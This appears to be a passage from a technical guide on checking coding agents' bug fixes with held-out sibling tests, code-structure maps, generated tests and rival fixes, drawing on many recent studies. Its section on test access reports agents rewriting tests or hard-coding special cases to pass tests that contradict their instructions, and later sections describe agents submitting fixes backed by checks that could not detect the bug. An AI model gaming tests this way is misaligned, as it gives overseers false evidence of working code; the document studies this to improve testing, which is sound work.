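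Larger programs had larger gaps, at least among the worst results. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 28, with no mention that it describes the worst runs.) The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and a typical bug fix changes far less code than any of these tasks. A more useful finding for someone checking fixes is that tests covering each feature separately can miss faults in how the features combine.

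Showing the agent more tests can narrow the gap, but doesn't always. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the shown set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but didn't know what mattered, and don't help when the work is too hard.

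Even a very large shown set can leave out a whole kind of condition. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using more than 900 test programs from GCC, a widely used compiler. Claude's compiler passed all of those programs, and 97.8% of SpecBench's shown tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The GCC programs were all valid C, so they could not have revealed this fault, however many were used.

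### Dividing the tests between agent and judge

None of these experiments compared ways of dividing the tests for an ordinary bug fix, so any recommendation involves some judgement. They do show, however, that letting the agent see a test can improve the fix, while holding the test out only helps measure the fix's quality. If the tester shows the agent every test, the code may be better, but the tester has no independent way to know. Hiding every test gives the tester good evidence about the fix, but the agent has to write it partly by guesswork.

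The agent should therefore see enough to understand the goal, which for the refund bug means the complaint, the written requirement and the shown test. It should also be able to run the project's existing tests, since agents can break old behaviour even when they have excellent tests for the new behaviour. The tester withholds the split-history and exact-limit tests.

Dividing tests by condition is better than dividing them at random. Suppose the tester writes six tests, each with one earlier refund and different dollar amounts, and hides three of them. Almost any fix that passes the three shown tests will pass the hidden ones, unless it has copied the dollar amounts from the shown tests. The hidden tests need to be true siblings that change a condition, such as the number of earlier refunds or the caller.

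The agent's instructions should state the rule that a hidden test checks. In the Django case, they could have included "Values that have no JSON form should look the same as before". The dictionary with the odd key could then have stayed hidden to check whether the code followed that rule.

This also applies to conditions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Leaving one out to see whether the agent thinks of it makes sense when studying agents, but not when a business needs the repair. The tester can state the condition, show a test for it if the wording might be unclear, and hold back a different test of the same condition.

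The agent should be able to read and run the shown tests but not edit them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared levels of test access using tests that contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by disobeying them. Hiding the tests almost eliminated such passes, but it also lowered scores on normal tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and stopped agents from rewriting the tests, though they could still add special cases to the code. The normal tasks were scored with the same tests the agents could read, so the recovery may include some overfitting.

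Zhong and colleagues also found that giving agents a way to stop and report a faulty test helped. For GPT-5, now an old model, this cut the share of impossible tasks it "passed" from 54% to 9%, although it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The instruction is only one sentence long, and the tester would want to know anyway if a test shown to the agent contradicts the requirement.

When a fix fails a held-out test, the tester has to decide how much to tell the agent. Reporting only "fail" reveals the least, but even current agents repair only a minority of their mistakes with that information. Pasting in the test reveals the exact values. It is usually better to describe the missed condition in words, such as "the limit must also hold when an order has several earlier refunds". The models in Patel and colleagues' study repaired most defects once someone had described them.

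After the team accepts a fix, it can add the held-out tests to the project's test suite, where they will catch the fault if anyone reintroduces it. Agents working on the project can then read those tests, so the next fix to `refund` will need new held-out siblings.

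## Using the structure of the code to find missed conditions

A tester can't write a sibling test for a caller nobody has noticed. In the refund example, the tester knew of two callers, the customer-service page and the nightly job, but other parts of the shop's software might call `refund` too. To find out, the tester needs structural context, or facts about how the code is connected: which functions call `refund`, which data they share, which other code resembles `refund`, and which tests run it.

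### What structural context contains

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, built searchable maps of code for a coding agent. Each map records a different kind of connection:

| Map | What it records | What it could reveal about `refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | which functions and classes each file defines, and which sit inside which | a class for gift-card orders with its own version of `refund` |
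| Call graph | which functions call which | the nightly job |
| Dependency graph | which files import which | files that could be using `refund` |
| Documentation | comments and descriptions attached to the code | a written rule about refunds the bank rejected |

Inheritance between classes is also worth checking, because a class can inherit faults from its parent. A map from code to tests shows which tests run a given function, and a search for similar code can find copies that aren't connected by function calls.

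A program builds these maps by parsing the source files. For Python, Sepidband and colleagues use a library that works out which definition each call refers to. For C and C++, they use a cruder method that matches each call to definitions with the same name. The agent or a person can then query the map. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool with separate commands for listing a function's callers, the code that a change to it would affect, and the test files that cover a source file.

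Maps of a program made without running it miss some connections. If a settings file names the function that the shop runs each night, no line of code contains that call. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), only 46.2% of the objects that agents worked with matched an entry in the dependency graph. An empty list of callers therefore doesn't prove that nothing calls the function.

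### Placing a fix and choosing siblings

An agent can use the structure of the code to put its fix in the right place, by following the calls from the reported failure down to the cause. A tester can use the same structure to choose sibling tests, by starting at the cause and following the calls back up to other functions that depend on it.

*XAgent* (Huynh, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that does the downward search by running code. The system writes one script that triggers the bug and a nearly identical one that doesn't. It then records every function call in both and looks for functions that ran only in the failing script.

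One of their examples is a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. If moving a slider cleared and redrew the figure, the window stopped responding to the mouse. One existing agent edited `on_changed`, a function mentioned in the bug report. Others chose `set_val`, the call that triggered the failure in the test script. The real fault was in `delaxes`, which removed the slider without releasing its hold on the mouse. The failing script ran 756 functions, but only 15 of them, including `delaxes`, did not run in the working script.

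This comparison helps an agent find the cause, but it doesn't tell the tester who else depends on `delaxes`.

### From `pairplot` to `scatterplot`

Another bug that Huynh and colleagues discuss, seaborn-2848, shows how the upward search leads to a sibling test. Seaborn is a Python library for statistical charts. Its `pairplot` function draws a grid of charts comparing each pair of measurements in a table. A user had data on three species of iris and asked `pairplot` to colour the points by species, but listed only two of them. Older versions hid the third species, but version 0.11.1 crashed with a `TypeError`.

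The bug report mentions only `pairplot`, but the fault was in `HueMapping._lookup_single`, which looks up the colour for a single value. The unlisted species had no colour, and the method treated the failed lookup as a problem with the type of data. The correct fix returns `(0, 0, 0, 0)`, a fully transparent colour.

According to Huynh and colleagues, leading agents interpreted the task as preventing `pairplot` from crashing. The agents focused on an internal function behind `pairplot` and tested their patches only on `pairplot`. Those patches failed the developers' tests, which also check `scatterplot`, a function that draws a single chart of points.

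A tester could have found this condition without seeing the developers' tests:

1. Follow the crash from `pairplot` down to `_lookup_single`.
2. List the functions that call `_lookup_single`, then the functions that call those, and continue up to the ones that users call themselves.
3. Pick one that the report doesn't mention, such as `scatterplot`.
4. Repeat the reported request through that function, with the same data and the same two species.

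The resulting test could look like this:

```
def test_scatterplot_hides_unlisted_species():
    iris = sns.load_dataset("iris")   # 50 flowers of each species
    chart = sns.scatterplot(
        data=iris, x="sepal_length", y="sepal_width",
        hue="species", hue_order=["setosa", "versicolor"])
    colours = chart.collections[0].get_facecolors()
    assert (colours[:, 3] > 0).sum() == 100
```

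The fourth number in each colour is its opacity, so the last line counts the visible points. A fix that only protects `pairplot` fails the test because `scatterplot` still crashes. A fix could make the unlisted points transparent or leave them out of the chart. Both are consistent with the bug report, and counting only visible points avoids rejecting either one.

XAgent arrived at `scatterplot` less formally, without listing callers. A language model reads the record of the agent that reproduced the bug, picks out the files and functions that agent found relevant, and writes three extra tests. In this case the selected context included `pairplot`'s documentation, which lists several kinds of plot, and one of the extra tests called both `scatterplot` and `histplot`. The agent writing the fix could run the extra tests, so they were shown tests, while the developers' tests stayed hidden.

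Huynh and colleagues tested XAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. XAgent resolved 58.0% of the tasks without the extra tests and 62.0% with them, a gain of 12 tasks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much structural context helped. No version of the system wrote three extra tests from the bug report alone, so some of the gain may have come from simply having more tests.

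### Why structure can't supply the right answer

A tester who knows that `scatterplot` shares code with `pairplot` knows where to look for missed conditions, but not what the chart should contain. XAgent's extra test, as Huynh and colleagues show it, only draws the charts and prints "Passed" if nothing crashes, so a fix that painted the unlisted species black would pass.

Related code can suggest how a fix should behave. Another Matplotlib bug involved a chart style that the developers had renamed. Looking up the old name with `plt.style.library` crashed, whereas `plt.style.use` accepted it and gave a warning. XAgent tested both, found the difference, and made `plt.style.library` give the same warning. The developers' tests required this warning, which the patches from three competing systems lacked.

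Two routes through the code can differ on purpose, or share a fault. Suppose a search for callers of `refund` turns up a page where managers send goodwill payments. The call graph shows that a fix to `refund` could start blocking some of those payments, but only the accounts department can say whether it should.

Code structure can reveal some errors regardless of the requirement. For example, if a fix renames a function and one caller still uses the old name, the program is wrong. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines eight categories of such failures by rules that connected parts of a repository must satisfy, covering things like imports and configuration. These checks are worth running, but they can't establish whether the shop should pay a $20 refund.

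A fix in an unexpected place is a good reason to test more callers, but not enough reason to reject the fix. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) reports that successful fixes for the same bug can change different places. In SWE-bench Verified, 20% of the reference fixes only add lines, so no existing line marks the correct place.

### The same mistake in several places

Function calls don't connect every place that needs the same repair. Developers copy code, or make the same mistake in two functions that do similar jobs, as they did with the escape codes in Django's two field types.

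Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SIBLINGREPAIR*, study bugs like this in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. They use "siblings" to mean the faulty places in the code, not tests. In 61% of these bugs, the failing tests didn't reach all the faulty places. Some tests stop at the first crash and might reach more of the faults once that crash is fixed. Others never run the remaining places, so an agent could repair one fault, see the shown tests pass, and leave the rest.

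In one bug in a mathematics library, the code used a model's full list of parameters where the calculation needed only those whose values were not yet fixed. The mistake occurred in three places across two methods, and the failing test crashed at the first. The repair tool started there and considered 639 other places in the code that the tests had run. It compared their wording, then used a language model's numerical representations to compare their meaning, which left 73 candidates. A further filter cut these to 24, and a language model then picked out the faulty ones and repaired them.

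Using DeepSeek v3.2, the tool correctly repaired 23 bugs of this kind, compared with 4 for Hercules, an older tool. Hercules builds its repairs from fixed templates, so the better search doesn't account for the whole difference. In one bug, the search discarded a faulty place that looked too different from the first, and in another, the language model selected a similar-looking line that was fine. A second stage, which tried the candidates one at a time, corrected both search errors.

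Liu and colleagues leave out code that no test runs, because they could not check a repair there. A tester should instead give that code priority, since no existing test will catch a fault in it.

Inheritance can also help find places that a fix missed. *SWE-ABS* (2026), the project that strengthened SWE-bench Verified's tests, gives an example from SymPy's `Permutation` class, which represents rearrangements of a list. Several methods created new objects using the name `Permutation` directly, so they didn't work properly for subclasses. An agent changed the main constructor but missed other methods that create objects. The original tests covered only the common constructors. The fix failed once the project added tests checking that operations on a subclass return objects of that subclass.

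### Choosing existing tests to run

In a large project, useful siblings may already exist among thousands of tests. An agent that changes `_lookup_single` should run the tests of `scatterplot`, but it has to know that they are relevant. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that maps Python code to tests so that agents can find the relevant ones.

The tool links tests to code largely by guessing from file names and folders, so it connects `test_foo.py` to `foo.py`. It also records calls, imports and inheritance. When a file changes, it gives each related test a score:

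score = 0.7 × weight for the kind of link + 0.3 × confidence in the link

A test linked directly to the changed code scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.965. A test that reaches it through one to three further calls scores 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.658. A sibling with a different caller will often have the lower score. The tool selects at most 50 tests by default, so direct tests could fill the selection and exclude that sibling.

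Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that they ran on consumer hardware. They gave the agent the map as a text file, with brief instructions to look up the related tests, run them and fix any failures.

| Result | No map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the agent produced a fix | 86 | 74 |
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 29 |
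| Working tests that the fixes broke | 562 | 155 |
| Fixes that broke at least one working test | 26 | 25 |

The paper's main result is that the number of broken tests fell by 72% with the map. But the share of fixes that broke something didn't fall, going from 30% without the map to about a third with it.

Two tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, explain the contrast. On the first, the fix made without the map broke all 322 working tests, while the fix made with it broke 12. On the second, the fix made without the map broke all 80, and the agent with the map produced no fix. These tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests. Without them, the totals are 160 broken tests without the map and 143 with it. The map may not even be the reason for the improvement on the first task, because an agent told to write tests first, but given no map, broke only 4 of the 322.

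Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests, rightly noting that a fix that breaks 322 is worse than a fix that breaks one. But someone deciding whether to accept a fix mostly needs to know how likely it is to break anything, and the map made no visible difference to that likelihood. In a second trial, with another small model and 25 tasks, the tool raised the number resolved from 6 to 8. No fix broke a test with or without the tool, so that trial can't show whether the tool prevents regressions.

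### Does more context produce better fixes?

The most useful experiment would give an agent one shown test, withhold a sibling test, and vary only the structural context it receives. No published study appears to have done this, so the combined effect is unknown. Ahmed and colleagues varied access to tests but not structural context. Other researchers have varied the context without pairing a shown test with a hidden sibling.

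The study of code maps comes closest. Sepidband, Shin and their co-authors ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 253 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and graded the fixes with hidden tests. Without a map, the agent resolved 49.0% of the tasks. With one, it used 17% to 26% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), but its fixes were not noticeably better. It resolved between 44.3% and 50.6% of the tasks, depending on the map.

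They helped more when the agent only had to locate the fault. Given a bug report for the Linux kernel, it had to name up to ten files that might contain the fault. Its recall, which measures how often the faulty file was on the list, rose from 0.72 to between 0.76 and 0.83.

The same researchers also had the agent write a fail-to-pass test from a bug report, which is closer to the tester's job. The agent succeeded on 44.7% of 161 reports without a map and 47.8% with the combined map, a difference of five tests. The maps also slowed the agent down and increased its token use.

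In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) compared 61 combinations of files, functions and lines on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They told GPT-5-mini where the developers had made their fix, so it didn't have to search, and gave it one attempt per combination. As expected, the success rate was 15 to 17 times higher with files than without, since a model can't reliably edit code it hasn't seen. Successful repairs were most common with about six to ten relevant files.

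Further structural context helped much less. Adding functions from the call graph gave no significant improvement over the faulty functions alone. Adding the ten lines before and after the faulty lines often made results worse, as did adding lines that a program analysis had connected to the faulty lines. Results were usually better when a language model chose the additional files than when a program chose them by following the imports, and the model chose fewer files.

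Before collecting data for a separate experiment, reported in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) recorded his prediction that outlines of the surrounding classes and functions would help Claude Sonnet 4.6 repair bugs that span several files. The model resolved 23 of 70 tasks with the outlines and 25 with the surrounding code deleted. It resolved 26 when given a short description of how the faulty functions call other code and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

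Sam-Bodden also repeated one condition exactly and got a different outcome on 6 of the 70 tasks, or about 9%, so small gains in other studies, including XAgent's 12 tasks out of 300, deserve some caution.

In both experiments, the model already knew where to edit and couldn't explore the code or run anything. The results are therefore only weak evidence about an agent that has to find the shared function behind a misleading report, and they aren't evidence about a tester who wants a list of callers.

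Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) tested the value of callers in *RECUBE*, though for a different task. They removed the function bodies from one Python file at a time, 366 in all, and had agents rebuild each file from the rest of the project. Tools that directed the agent to the file's callers raised the share of files that passed every test by up to 7.56 percentage points. Callers help here because they show what the rest of the program requires from the missing code.

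Even so, agents that read more of the callers didn't do better overall. For the two models they examined, Hong and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in only one of four difficulty groups, the second hardest. A tester shouldn't assume that an agent that has looked at every caller will repair them all.

The agent's own ability matters too. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) built a tool that supplies context from across a project and tried it on bugs that need edits in several places. It improved the repair accuracy of Gemini-cli, one of the weaker agents in their study, by about 21%. They counted a repair as accurate if it passed all the available tests, so some of the improvement may come from fixes that pass the tests without being correct.

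Values recorded while a program runs can reveal conditions that a map of its code doesn't contain. *CONTRAFIX* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes an input that crashes a program, makes small changes to it, and compares the variants that still crash with those that don't. For one bug in mruby, a call with 62 arguments worked and a call with 63 crashed. This gives the agent the limit its fix must enforce and gives a tester two values for sibling tests. Reviewers judged 58.2% of the system's validated patches correct, compared with 31.3% for the strongest competing system. The system also reuses lessons from earlier repairs, so comparing inputs can't explain the whole difference.

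### From a changed function to sibling tests

The evidence for giving agents more structural context is mixed, but a tester can put that context to a simpler use, listing conditions that the shown test leaves out. The tester can start with the function where the fault seems to lie. Once the agent has finished, a program can list the names of the functions the agent changed, so the tester can write the tests without reading the fix.

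1. **Start from the shared function.** If the agent changed only the customer-service page, add `refund` to the list, because the page calls it.
2. **List the callers.** Follow the calls up to the pages, commands or scheduled jobs that start them. Search settings files for the function's name as well, since a call graph can miss those connections.
3. **List the shared state.** Find the data that the function reads or changes, and any other code that changes the same data. For `refund`, that includes whatever removes an entry from `order.refunds` when the bank rejects a payment.
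4. **Look for similar code.** Check copies, inheriting classes, and other routes to the same result.
5. **Read the code at each place.** Summaries leave out too much. When Sam-Bodden asked a model 45 questions about how some classes behave, it answered 27 correctly from the source code and 4 from a summary.
6. **Compare each place with the written requirement.** If the requirement doesn't say whether the rule applies there, ask whoever owns it.
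7. **Write one sibling for each remaining place.** Keep the input from the shown test and change only the place. If there are too many, begin with code that no existing test runs and code where a mistake would be expensive. Then validate the test like any other sibling.

For the refund bug, the list of callers leads to a test in which the nightly job requests a $30 refund for a customer who paid $50 and has already received $30 back. The job must not pay. This test catches a fix that protects only the customer-service page.

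## Making further tests when none has been held out

A tester needs to know both where a fault might remain and what result to expect. A computer can run `refund` on thousands of invented orders in a few minutes, but it can't determine which requests the shop should pay. Researchers call this the oracle problem. Most bug reports come with one test or none, and the main ways of making more differ in how they get the expected result.

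| Kind of test | Where the expected result comes from | Example for the refund bug |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | what the program did before the fix | The old code paid the last $20 of a $50 order, so the new code should too |
| Generated from the report | a model's reading of the report | A model turns the complaint into a test that refuses the second $30 refund |
| Comparison of rival fixes | a person, who judges only the cases where the fixes disagree | One fix pays a $20 request and another refuses it |
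| Built to defeat wrong fixes | the written requirement, or a reference fix | Someone writes a fix that counts only the latest refund, then a test that it fails |

### Recording what the program does now

EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, runs the existing program on many inputs and saves its outputs as the expected results. Most programs give the right output on most inputs, so most of these tests are sound. But if an input triggers the bug, EvoSuite saves the wrong output as the expected result.

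If a similar tool ran the shop's old code on the two sibling cases, it would record that the shop pays $20 after an earlier refund of $30. That result is correct, and a test based on it would expose the fix that allows only one refund per order. The tool would also record that the shop pays $30 after earlier refunds of $20 and $10. That result is the bug, so a test that required it would reject every correct fix.

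UnsatGuided, the method that Yu and colleagues illustrated with the toy function, is meant to remove such tests automatically. It works with Nopol, a tool that repairs `if` conditions in Java programs. Nopol first finds a fix that passes the trusted tests, which people wrote. UnsatGuided then adds the generated tests one at a time, rerunning Nopol after each, and discards a test if Nopol can't find a fix within twice the time the first repair took. The rationale is that a test that contradicts the trusted ones has probably recorded the fault.

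For the toy function, a generated test would record the wrong result f(5) = 4. If the trusted tests include f(1) = 2 and f(7) = 8, no condition the repair tool can build satisfies all three, so UnsatGuided correctly discards the generated test.

Now suppose the trusted tests are f(0) = -1, f(1) = 2, f(6) = 7 and f(8) = 7. The repair tool may choose the condition `x > 0 && x < 7`, which is an incomplete fix because f(7) still returns 6. The generated test f(7) = 6 expects that wrong answer, but UnsatGuided keeps it because it doesn't contradict the other tests. Any fix that corrects f(7) would then fail this test.

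A better filter would not solve this. Recorded tests help prevent regressions on inputs that the old program handled correctly. On inputs it handled incorrectly, every recorded answer is wrong. Discarding those tests would prevent harm, but it would leave no information about what the program should do on those inputs, which is what an incomplete fix lacks.

Yu and colleagues tried 224 bugs from four Java projects, and Nopol produced a fix for 42 of them. To check these fixes, they took the right answers from the developers' corrected code. They found regressions in 19 fixes and incomplete repairs in 13; 6 fixes had both defects. UnsatGuided reduced the regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs but removed them completely for only 6. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, 2 improved, 2 got worse and 9 stayed the same.

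The paper's results for each bug, added together, show that the filter contributed little. EvoSuite generated about 70,600 tests for the 42 bugs, and only 260 of them recorded a fault. UnsatGuided discarded 20 of those 260, along with about 920 sound tests. The bad tests did limited damage because they were rare, but their rarity also means the generator seldom reached the faulty inputs. The generated tests found no problem with 14 wrong fixes. The number of correct fixes rose from 2 to 3.

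The filter is even less suitable for a coding agent because, unlike Nopol, an agent isn't limited to simple conditions. For example, the fix that refuses only repeated refund amounts passes both the shown test and the test that wrongly requires a $30 payment after refunds of $20 and $10.

A person therefore has to sort the intended changes from the regressions. The tester can write tests that record the old code's behaviour, run them on the fixed code, and look at the failures. Each failure marks an input whose result has changed, and the tester checks that change against the requirement. In the refund example, a correct fix should change the result after refunds of $20 and $10. If a fix also changes the result for the last $20 of an order from "pay" to "refuse", it has caused a regression. An incomplete fix is harder to spot this way because it changes too few results, and an unchanged result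 produces no failure for the tester to examine.

### Writing tests from the report

A bug report usually describes something about the inputs that trigger the bug, so it can supply expected outputs that the old program can't. A model can use the report to write a test that should fail on the old code. Ahmed and colleagues obtained their test of a single dictionary for django-12308 this way.

*SWE-Doctor* compares three systems built to write such tests. The researchers added each one to mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that normally writes its own test to reproduce the bug. They then ran the agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Only fail-to-pass tests counted as valid.

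| Source of the test | Valid tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | not reported | 74 |
| e-Otter++ | 50 | 71 |
| Issue2Test | 42 | 71 |
| AssertFlip | 70 | 73 |

A difference of one to three bugs could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the specialised systems helped. AssertFlip works around the oracle problem by first writing a test that passes on the faulty code, then reversing the assertion so that the test checks for the behaviour requested in the bug report. It produced by far the most valid tests but didn't lead to more fixes.

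When the generated test was invalid, the agent fixed two or three fewer bugs than it did with its own test. An agent that keeps editing until such a test passes is working towards the wrong result. Valid tests made little difference, with results ranging from one fewer fix to two more. Some of them covered only one of several requirements, as with the Chinese text in django-13512.

The proposed remedy is to write several tests. The *SWE-Doctor* system has a model split the report into separate requirements and write a test for each one. It runs each test on the old code and revises the test until it fails for the reason stated in the requirement. A model then uses a debugger, which can pause a program and show its values, to trace each failure to a likely cause. The repair agent receives these findings and a list of the requirements to check before it finishes.

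Across five models, this system fixed an average of 59.4% of 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 50.5% for mini-SWE-agent alone. On 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 75.7% and 73.7%. Many of SWE-bench Pro's tests are faulty, but both agents faced the same ones.

To see which part helped, the researchers reran 50 of the SWE-bench Pro bugs with GPT-5.4-mini and removed one part at a time. The full system fixed 28. It fixed 23 or 24 with a single generated test instead of several, depending on the generator, and 24 with several tests but no debugger. The plain agent fixed 22. Where the generated tests were valid, using several without the debugger raised the success rate from 53% to 60%, which is one extra bug in a sample this small. These results are weak evidence that covering each requirement separately produces better fixes, although the approach is sensible.

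The system also takes only requirements that the report states, so that the model doesn't invent any. If the report describes a single case, as the accounts department's complaint does, splitting it may yield only one test. The repair agent uses the findings from every test, so none can serve as an independent check afterwards. A team that wants such a check could generate one test per requirement in the same way and withhold some from the agent.

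### What an agent's own tests prove

Coding agents often write tests without being asked, but *FeatureArc* gives reason for caution about using these in place of the missing sibling tests. When an agent's own last test had passed, its code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50.4% for all stages. Even when the agent's last test had failed, the code passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time.

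Part of the problem is that agents were often building on their own earlier mistakes. A single bug fix is more like a stage that follows a successful one. In those stages, the hidden tests passed 70% of the time overall and about 71% of the time when the stage ended with the agent's own test passing, so the agent's test still added almost no information.

In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every listed requirement and saw its last test pass, yet the code failed the hidden tests. The most common cause, in 54% of these stages, was wrong logic or a misread specification. One of the researchers examined 60 such stages and found that in 34 of them a specification had explicitly stated the missed behaviour.

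These tasks involved building features, and the reference solutions changed a median of 426 lines of source code per stage, so the percentages don't apply to small fixes. Xu and Wu (2026) studied repairs in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt 110 Python tasks several times each and saved all 3,730 checks that it ran after its first edit to the code. They then reran each check on the original code, on the agent's code as it stood when the agent ran the check, and on the reference fix.

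For the agent, 2,548 of the checks had passed, and these also gave usable results on the other versions:

| On the original code | On the reference fix | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | 1,007 |
| fails | fails | 370 |
| passes | passes | 1,141 |
| passes | fails | 30 |

The checks in the last two rows make up 46% of the total. They would have passed even if the agent had changed nothing, so they are no evidence that it fixed the bug. In Xu and Wu's example, a date-formatting bug affects only certain regional settings, but the agent tests only that the function returns text.

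Most of these checks aren't worthless, since a guarding test also passes on both the original code and the reference fix. More worryingly, in 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix after one or more passing checks, none of which would have failed on the original code. On a subset of 20 tasks, this happened in 18.9% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 40.5% with GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model.

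The 370 checks in the second row, 27% of all those that detect the bug, also reject the developers' fix. Some of the developers' fixes may be incomplete, but many of these checks probably depend on details of the agent's own code. A team should therefore be wary of using one agent's tests to judge another agent's fix.

Xu and Wu also tried to improve the checks while the agent worked. In some runs, a message after each passing check reminded the agent to consider whether that check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. In others, the surrounding program reran the check on the original code and reported the result.

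| | No message | Reminder | Result on the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended without a check able to detect the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Tasks resolved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Reporting the result gave the agent better evidence but did not measurably improve its fixes. With GPT-5.6 Terra, reporting the result did no better than the reminder. Another approach required the agent to submit a plan and go through a separate verification phase before finishing. On the 20-task subset, this cut the share of runs without a useful check from 18.9% to 8.3%.

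It also helps if the test writer hasn't seen a wrong solution. Xu and Wu cite a 2026 study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, who found that tests written after exposure to incorrect code caught fewer faults than tests written independently. A team can do this by starting a separate agent session with the written requirement and instructions for calling the function, but no access to the fix. A person should still check the expected results, because both sessions could misread the same sentence of the requirement.

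### Comparing rival fixes

If two agents repair the same bug independently, the tester can run both fixes on the same inputs and compare the results. If the requirement allows only one result for an input and the fixes produce different ones, at least one fix is wrong.

Of the two wrong fixes for the refund bug, one refuses repeated amounts and the other allows only one refund per order. They give different results for the request for the last $20 of the order, and for the $30 request after refunds of $20 and $10. A program could find both cases among thousands of generated orders. The tester then only has to use the requirement to decide the correct result in those two cases, which shows that each fix is wrong in one of them.

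Older research used similar ideas to examine one patch at a time. Yu and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Xin and Reiss that generates inputs on which a patch changes the program's behaviour and relies on people to supply the correct results. They also describe Opad, which generates inputs by fuzzing and counts only crashes and memory errors as failures. Opad needs no person to judge its results, but it would miss an error such as a shop paying the wrong refund.

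Agreement between fixes is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because agents often make the same mistake. *SWE-ABS* gives an example from Django's code for starting the PostgreSQL database's command-line client. The task was to pass the password to the client through an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another. Python requires the variable's value to be text, so the reference fix converts the password to text first. The developers' test used only the password `secret`, which is already text.

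Of the patches from 30 leading agents, 25 left out the conversion and still passed that test. Those 25 fail if the password is stored as a number. Comparing them with a correct patch on a numeric password would reveal the problem, but a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. The tester should settle each disagreement by checking the requirement, regardless of how many agents are on each side.

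### Building tests to defeat wrong fixes

The *SWE-ABS* project used wrong fixes deliberately, to strengthen the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. Its procedure runs as follows, with GPT-5 doing the writing:

1. The model receives the report, the reference fix and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that seem to depend on details of the reference fix.
2. A program finds the lines of code connected to the fix within the same function or class. The model writes tests for those that no test has run yet.
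3. The model writes altered versions of the reference fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves the same as the reference.
4. If a version judged wrong passes the new tests, the model writes a test to catch it. If a version judged equivalent fails a test, the model loosens that test.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

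Without the 53 tasks whose new tests the researchers had to correct for being too strict, the count falls to 1,683 patches, or about 15%. The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The agents date from 2025, so today's rate could be different, but many patches counted as successes clearly had not solved the whole problem.

The simplest step, the first round of new tests, produced most of the gain, exposing at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the remaining lines raised this to 198, and the tests aimed at wrong fixes raised it to 251. Covering more lines may have added so little because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result closely enough to catch the fault.

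The procedure needs a reference fix, so it suits benchmarks better than new bugs. For a new bug, a tester can still use the third step by asking a model for several fixes that pass the shown test but violate the written requirement, as the fix that counts only the latest refund does. The tester confirms that each fix is wrong, then writes a test that the fix fails.

### What to try first, and what it costs

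No study has compared all of these methods on the same bugs, so this order is a judgement based on how much effort each method takes and what it can catch.

1. **Run the existing tests on the original code.** This includes any tests that the agent wrote. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the reruns added a median of 11 seconds per repair. Any test that passes there is at best a guarding test.
2. **Generate a test for each requirement.** A separate session should do this, preferably before the fix exists. The whole *SWE-Doctor* process, including the debugging, added 12 to 20 cents per bug to the cost of the plain agent. Checking the expected results will probably cost more in staff time.
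3. **Record the old behaviour and look for changes.** UnsatGuided took between 6 minutes and 24 hours per bug on average, but mostly because it repeated the repair for every generated test. Someone checking a finished fix only has to generate the tests and run them again. The main expense is reading through the changed results.
4. **Get a rival fix.** One more run of a plain agent cost 23 cents per bug on SWE-bench Verified and 52 cents on SWE-bench Pro. Someone then has to settle each disagreement, which is most worthwhile when the team has no reference fix and can't easily write a correct version itself.
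5. **Build tests against wrong fixes.** The *SWE-ABS* researchers spent $4.98 for each task whose tests they managed to strengthen, and they had reference fixes to work from. Without one, a person has to do more of the checking.

For a routine fix, the first three steps are usually enough. A rival fix and a set of deliberately wrong ones make more sense for code like `refund`, where a mistake costs money, or for a benchmark that will be used to evaluate many agents.

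## Reading the result and deciding whether to accept the fix

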